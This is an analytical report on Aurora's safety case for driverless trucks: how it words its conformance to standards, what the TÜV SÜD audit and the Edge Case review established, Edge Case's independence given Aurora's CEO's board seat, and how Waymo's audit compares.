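Aurora has made parts of its maintenance argument public. Its *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) gives the example claim that a company can sufficiently maintain and service its self-driving vehicles. It lists maintenance requirements, procedures and guidelines as possible evidence, but doesn't mention inspection in the example. In its 2025 safety report, Aurora said that running trucks between its own terminals lets it control inspections before and after each trip, and it listed inspection and maintenance results among the data it can use to monitor safety. Aurora evidently has an inspection process, and its safety case for driverless trucks probably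 addresses it.

The argument will become harder to make as the business grows. According to the same report, Aurora was exploring deliveries directly to customers' sites, and it has long planned for trucks that customers own and run. Someone other than Aurora's staff might then inspect the truck, and the safety case would have to show why Aurora can rely on that person.

The links between branches of the argument matter too, because functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity work can address the same hazard. A truck might fail to see a stopped car because a sensor broke, because glare exceeded the sensor's limits or because an attacker altered its data. If separate teams analyze these causes and the safety case doesn't connect their work, each team may rely on a protection that another cause would defeat. For instance, a backup sensor can take over from a broken one but may be useless if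 glare blinds both.

Aurora considers faults, performance limits, design weaknesses and misuse together when it identifies hazards, and its fault management system also responds to suspected intrusions. These are the right kinds of links for the engineering to make, but they don't establish that the safety case explains them.

### What Aurora claims, standard by standard

In its 2025 safety report, Aurora uses noticeably different language for different standards.

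| Standard or guidance | Aurora's wording | What the wording establishes |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | "applicable to self-driving technology" | The standard is relevant; nothing about Aurora's own practice |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | "drawing from", as well as "applicable" | Aurora uses some of their methods |
| AVSC practice on first responders | Aurora's guide is "aligned with applicable guidance" | Alignment |
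| Various documents from SAE, AVSC, IEEE and CVSA | "internally assessed its conformance" | Aurora carried out its own assessments |
| AVSC guidance on safety management systems | "conforms with" | A claim of conformance, which the testing company TÜV SÜD also audited |

IEEE is a professional body for engineers, and CVSA, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, develops procedures for inspecting trucks. Aurora doesn't say which of the organizations' documents it assessed itself against or what it concluded. A company can assess its conformance and find that it falls short, so the sentence doesn't establish that Aurora conforms to any of them. The list doesn't include UL or ISO, though Aurora introduces it with "such as", so it may not be complete.

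Aurora claims conformance for safety management, so its weaker wording for UL 4600 and the two ISO standards is probably deliberate. It used similarly cautious wording in 2021, when it called its framework "informed by" a group of standards that included UL 4600 and said that some of its safety metrics aligned with practices from UL and others. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) described the company's approach to existing standards as "harmonize and adapt" and argued that no single test, standard or best practice could cover all of an autonomous vehicle's safety.

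That position gives Aurora a principled reason to treat UL 4600 as one source among many. Beuse was also wary of seals of approval while still at Uber, telling Mobility Engineering that there was always an "initial appeal" to being able to say "I got some stamp". Aurora may also have a legal reason not to claim conformance publicly, since after a serious crash opposing lawyers could test that claim against the standard's hundreds of pages of prompts. Outsiders still can't tell from this how many of UL 4600's requirements Aurora meets.

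In October 2025, Aurora made a stronger statement about a different document, a best practice on safety cases that the AVSC had just published and to which Aurora had contributed. Beuse (2025), in *Guiding the Industry*, called it "a standard we meet and exceed". The best practice focuses on the lowest-level claims, which are detailed and testable and which evidence must support directly. Companies can use it with different safety case structures.

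That is a claim of conformance by Aurora's own judgment. The claim is believable, since Aurora helped write the practice and already had experience of closing claims with evidence, but Beuse gives no clause-by-clause results and names no outside assessor. Waymo (2025) gave more information when it announced that TÜV SÜD had confirmed its adherence to an AVSC practice on remote assistance. Meeting the AVSC practice also doesn't establish conformance to UL 4600, because a company could support every low-level claim with excellent evidence and still have left out a claim about inspecting the brakes.

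The closest thing to an outside statement on UL 4600 came in 2026, from a review that Aurora commissioned. Edge Case compared Aurora's safety case with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other documents, and found it "substantively aligned with industry best practices". The published finding is of alignment rather than conformance, and it refers to best practices in general without naming UL 4600.

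## What have outside audits of Aurora established?

Aurora has commissioned two outside reviews whose conclusions are public. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024, and Edge Case reviewed its safety case in 2026. Most other public information about Aurora's safety work comes from the company itself, largely through its safety report, a voluntary filing that NHTSA encourages. Such filings vary in depth and rigor, and some "read like marketing brochures", according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025).

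### How Aurora manages safety risk

Aurora based its safety management system (SMS), the company-wide policies and checks for managing risk, on long-standing aerospace guidance. The nuclear industry also uses such systems. Aurora's SMS has four parts.

| Part | Purpose | Examples at Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets the rules and assigns responsibility | No punishment for reporting a concern; procedures for grounding the test fleet |
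| Safety risk management | Identifies and analyzes risks and gives each an owner | One risk matrix for all the safety disciplines; set triggers for a risk assessment |
| Safety assurance | Checks whether safety measures are working | Concern reports, investigations, safety performance indicators, internal audits |
| Safety promotion | Builds knowledge and a safety culture | Training for every new hire, refresher courses, specialized training for some roles |

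Suppose a technician finds that a sensor mount has worked loose on several trucks. The technician files a Safety Concern Report, and the safety assurance team works with hardware engineers to find the root cause and assign a fix. The head of hardware, as the "process owner", is responsible for the risk and must make sure it is remedied. If the technician believes the risk is unreasonable, Aurora's policy also lets them report it as possible grounds for taking the test fleet off the road.

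The process owners make up the Safety Review Board, which supports Urmson. As Accountable Executive, he is ultimately accountable for safety. Having one accountable person makes it less likely that a risk goes unaddressed because no department owns it, but he also answers to investors for growth, so a lot depends on whether he hears bad news in full. Aurora has made its safety organization independent. Aurora also meets monthly with an external Safety Advisory Board, which has only an advisory role and includes a former head of NHTSA and a former Boeing chief pilot.

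The safety case makes claims about the SMS, supported by evidence that the SMS works, and Aurora uses the SMS to run the safety case. One of the company's top safety objectives is to complete and maintain a closed safety case for every release to public roads. Aurora explained in 2022 that staff present the status of the safety cases, including assumptions, limitations and open findings, to the Safety Review Board each quarter.

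In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, written at Edge Case, Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain why a vehicle's safety case needs claims about the company behind it. They argue that readers can trust the rest of the case once it has established that the organization is safe. Most of the evidence in Aurora's safety case comes from its own engineers. A test report on the backup steering, for example, is worth much less if the engineer who wrote it would have been afraid to report a failure.

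### The TÜV SÜD audit

Aurora commissioned the audit in June 2024. Over two months, TÜV SÜD reviewed documents and evidence and interviewed Urmson, the leaders of the safety organization and what Aurora calls "randomized employees" from across the company. Those last interviews are valuable because a company can prepare its executives for an auditor more easily than it can prepare everyone.

The auditors assessed Aurora's SMS against AVSC00007, the AVSC's report on adapting an SMS to automated driving. Bijoy Bhaskaran, a director at TÜV SÜD's American company, said that Aurora had "consistently implemented" it, according to Aurora's announcement. The auditors also praised the independence of the safety organization and Aurora's willingness to act on outside advice. Aurora's safety report adds that the auditors verified that the SMS was effective and concluded that the team "goes above and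 beyond industry guidance".

In 2024 Aurora described the audit as a check of its "alignment" with AVSC00007, and in 2025 as a check of its "conformity". Bhaskaran's word, "implemented", is closer to "conformity", so the audit is the clearest outside confirmation Aurora has made public for any named document.

That document covers how a company manages safety. TÜV SÜD did not audit the truck or assess Aurora against UL 4600, ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. A company could handle every concern report properly and still build a truck that brakes too late for a stopped car, if nobody had noticed and reported the problem.

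TÜV SÜD also finished its audit months before Aurora began hauling freight with no human driving, and AVSC00007 is about managing safety during "testing and evaluation". The findings therefore cannot show how well the SMS has worked in driverless operation since then, or how well it will work with a much larger fleet.

### What Edge Case examined

Edge Case's review dealt more directly with whether the trucks are safe. Aurora hired Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026 for a three-month review, and Edge Case announced the result on 25 June. Its reviewers examined the structure of the whole safety case and a sample of its claims, which they chose themselves. They had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff.

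Besides UL 4600 and ISO 26262, the reviewers checked the safety case against an AVSC best practice on assessing safety case claims and NHTSA's safety elements, the twelve topics that the regulator asks developers to address in voluntary filings. Edge Case's announcement does not name ISO 21448, but its list ends with "and more", so the reviewers may have used it too. There is no public outside finding on how Aurora deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction.

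Edge Case called the safety case "substantively aligned" with best practices and concluded that it was well structured and actively maintained. Maintenance matters because Aurora often changes its software, routes and trucks, and Wagner and Carlan warn that a safety case that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety.

Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, when true, give enough confidence in the conclusion. A valid argument is sound if its premises are true. Edge Case could judge whether Aurora's argument was valid because it reviewed the entire structure, but it could judge soundness only for the claims it sampled.

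Edge Case did not disclose the size of its sample, which affects how much can be concluded from it. If, for example, 10 out of 500 claims lacked adequate evidence, a reviewer who checked 50 at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. Experienced reviewers would probably do better, because they would concentrate on the claims that matter most or look weakest. But Edge Case announced that it had "confirmed Aurora's safety claims are backed by hard facts", and a sample can't establish that for all of them.

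Edge Case also didn't say which of Aurora's several safety cases it reviewed, referring only to the "Safety Case". The review probably ended before Aurora closed the safety case for its second-generation trucks. Much of the argument presumably applies to those trucks too, but Aurora had to produce new evidence for anything that depends on the new hardware.

### What a thorough review involves

Two papers from April 2026 give a better idea of what such a review should examine. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a three-stage method that Wagner has applied to several developers' safety cases. Assessors examine the argument partly by tracing it to safety cases that other experts have reviewed, including Edge Case's open framework. They then evaluate the quality of the evidence. Wagner co-founded Edge Case, so its reviewers may well have used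 something similar at Aurora, though the company has not confirmed this.

In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo (2026) start from the individual claims instead. They assess whether each claim has "procedural support" and whether it has support from implementation. Roughly, the first means that a suitable procedure exists, and the second means that it is carried out.

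Brake inspections show why a reviewer needs all of these checks. If the argument has no claim about brake inspections, the reviewer could discover the omission by comparing it with another safety case. If there is one, the reviewer can judge the inspection procedure and then use inspection records to see whether anyone follows it. Even complete records could be poor evidence if the inspectors did not know how to recognize worn brakes.

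### Alignment and conformance

"Substantively aligned" is a looser, overall judgment than a finding of conformance to UL 4600, which would have to account for every requirement that applies. It could mean that the safety case covers the same substance in a different form, or that it covers only most of the substance. Edge Case didn't explain which it meant. It also gave one verdict for best practices as a group, so readers can't tell whether Aurora did better against ISO 26262 than against UL 4600.

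Developers can commission a more specific review than Aurora's. TÜV SÜD and Edge Case's review of Gatik, another developer of driverless trucks, covered how Gatik's safety case conformed to UL 4600, among other things, according to FreightWaves' *Third-party validation*. Aurora may have had good reasons to ask for a broader review, given its policy of adapting standards.

Neither Aurora nor Edge Case appears to have published the full report or a list of shortcomings. A report probably exists, because Edge Case mentions "report content" in its announcement. Edge Case also promised "detailed reports" to Aurora's competitor Torc (2025). Three months of work on hundreds of claims would normally turn up something to improve. Outsiders would learn more from a list of those findings, with Aurora's responses, than from the praise. Even a count of met and unmet requirements, like the ratios two researchers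 in Japan calculated for Uber's framework, would help.

### How independent was Edge Case?

The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) asks whether an applicant's safety case has passed an audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors". There is little reason to doubt Edge Case's competence. Its experts wrote the first draft of UL 4600, and it has experience with both ISO standards and with assessing complex defense systems, a combination few firms have. Helping write UL 4600 gives it no obvious reason to be lenient and may make it stricter, since it benefits when people take the standard seriously.

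Its independence is more doubtful. Aurora chose and hired Edge Case, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. According to Edge Case Research (2019), he and the engineering software company ANSYS led a $7 million funding round in the firm in 2019, and he joined the board as part of the investment. Aurora (2026) confirmed in its April proxy filing, a document for shareholders, that he still had the seat, but did not disclose whether he still owned shares in Edge Case. If he does, he stands to benefit when Aurora gives the firm work.

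The same filing lists transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. None is with Edge Case, although Aurora had hired the firm by then. The fee may have been below the threshold, or Aurora may have decided that Urmson's interest was not material. Aurora's policy also approves in advance some smaller deals with companies where an Aurora executive is only a director or a minor shareholder, so its audit committee may never have considered this contract individually.

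Edge Case also had an earlier tie to Aurora. My TechDecisions reported that Victoria Chibuogu Nneji, a lead engineer at Edge Case, served on Aurora's Safety Advisory Board. Nneji was no longer among the members listed in Aurora's 2025 safety report.

Edge Case disclosed Urmson's board seat in the announcement and said he has no part in selecting projects or in "reviewing or influencing report content". If the firm keeps to that, he could not have softened a finding himself. But its managers still knew they were judging a company run by one of their own directors. The seat would not obviously disqualify Edge Case under UL 4600, which allows even a developer's own employee to be the assessor. The public may reasonably expect more distance between the two companies, since both promote the review as independent.

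Edge Case has commercial reasons to be both strict and lenient. It has other clients in the industry, and its reviews would lose their value if customers and regulators stopped believing them. But developers pay for the reviews and need favorable ones. The head of safety at Outrider, which automates trucks in distribution yards, told FreightWaves that large customers require outside validation of safety cases. TÜV SÜD faces the same pressures, though neither it nor Aurora has disclosed a comparable tie between TÜV SÜD and Urmson.

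These ties are a good reason to give little weight to the adjectives in the announcement, but not to dismiss the review, because Edge Case evidently had the skill and access to find serious problems. Publishing the report would make Edge Case's independence matter less, since other engineers could then check the reasoning.

Koopman, who co-founded Edge Case, could be a useful critic of the review, but he does not appear to have commented on it publicly. His biography for a June 2026 conference, Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *Philip Koopman*, describes him as faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon, and *Philip Koopman*, from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, calls him a consultant. Neither mentions Edge Case, so he has probably left, but it is not clear when, or whether he kept a financial stake. His opinions about UL 4600 should not be read as the firm's.

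### How Waymo's audit compares

Waymo announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case program. The auditors reviewed the company's policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process. They also interviewed staff to check that Waymo applied those policies consistently.

The published result refers to specific documents and leaves less room for interpretation than Aurora's "substantively aligned". TÜV SÜD confirmed that the program adheres to "all the guidance" in the AVSC's best practice on assessing safety cases. It also found that the program satisfies the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of such cases.

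But TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo makes and manages its safety case, and announced no verdict on whether the evidence supports the claims about Waymo's vehicles. Edge Case examined some of Aurora's claims and the evidence behind them, so its review went deeper, though its conclusion was vaguer. Neither Waymo's announcement nor Edge Case's lists any shortcomings.

Both reviews used the same best practice, which AVSC (2025) published to help assessors judge whether safety arguments are credible and well supported. Waymo and Aurora, which helped to write it, are both AVSC members, as Blanco (2025) noted in a magazine for automotive engineers. Members must reach "100% consensus" before publishing a best practice, according to SAE Update (2024). The guidance therefore has the support of companies that have built safety cases, but any of them could have blocked a requirement it did not want an auditor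 to apply.
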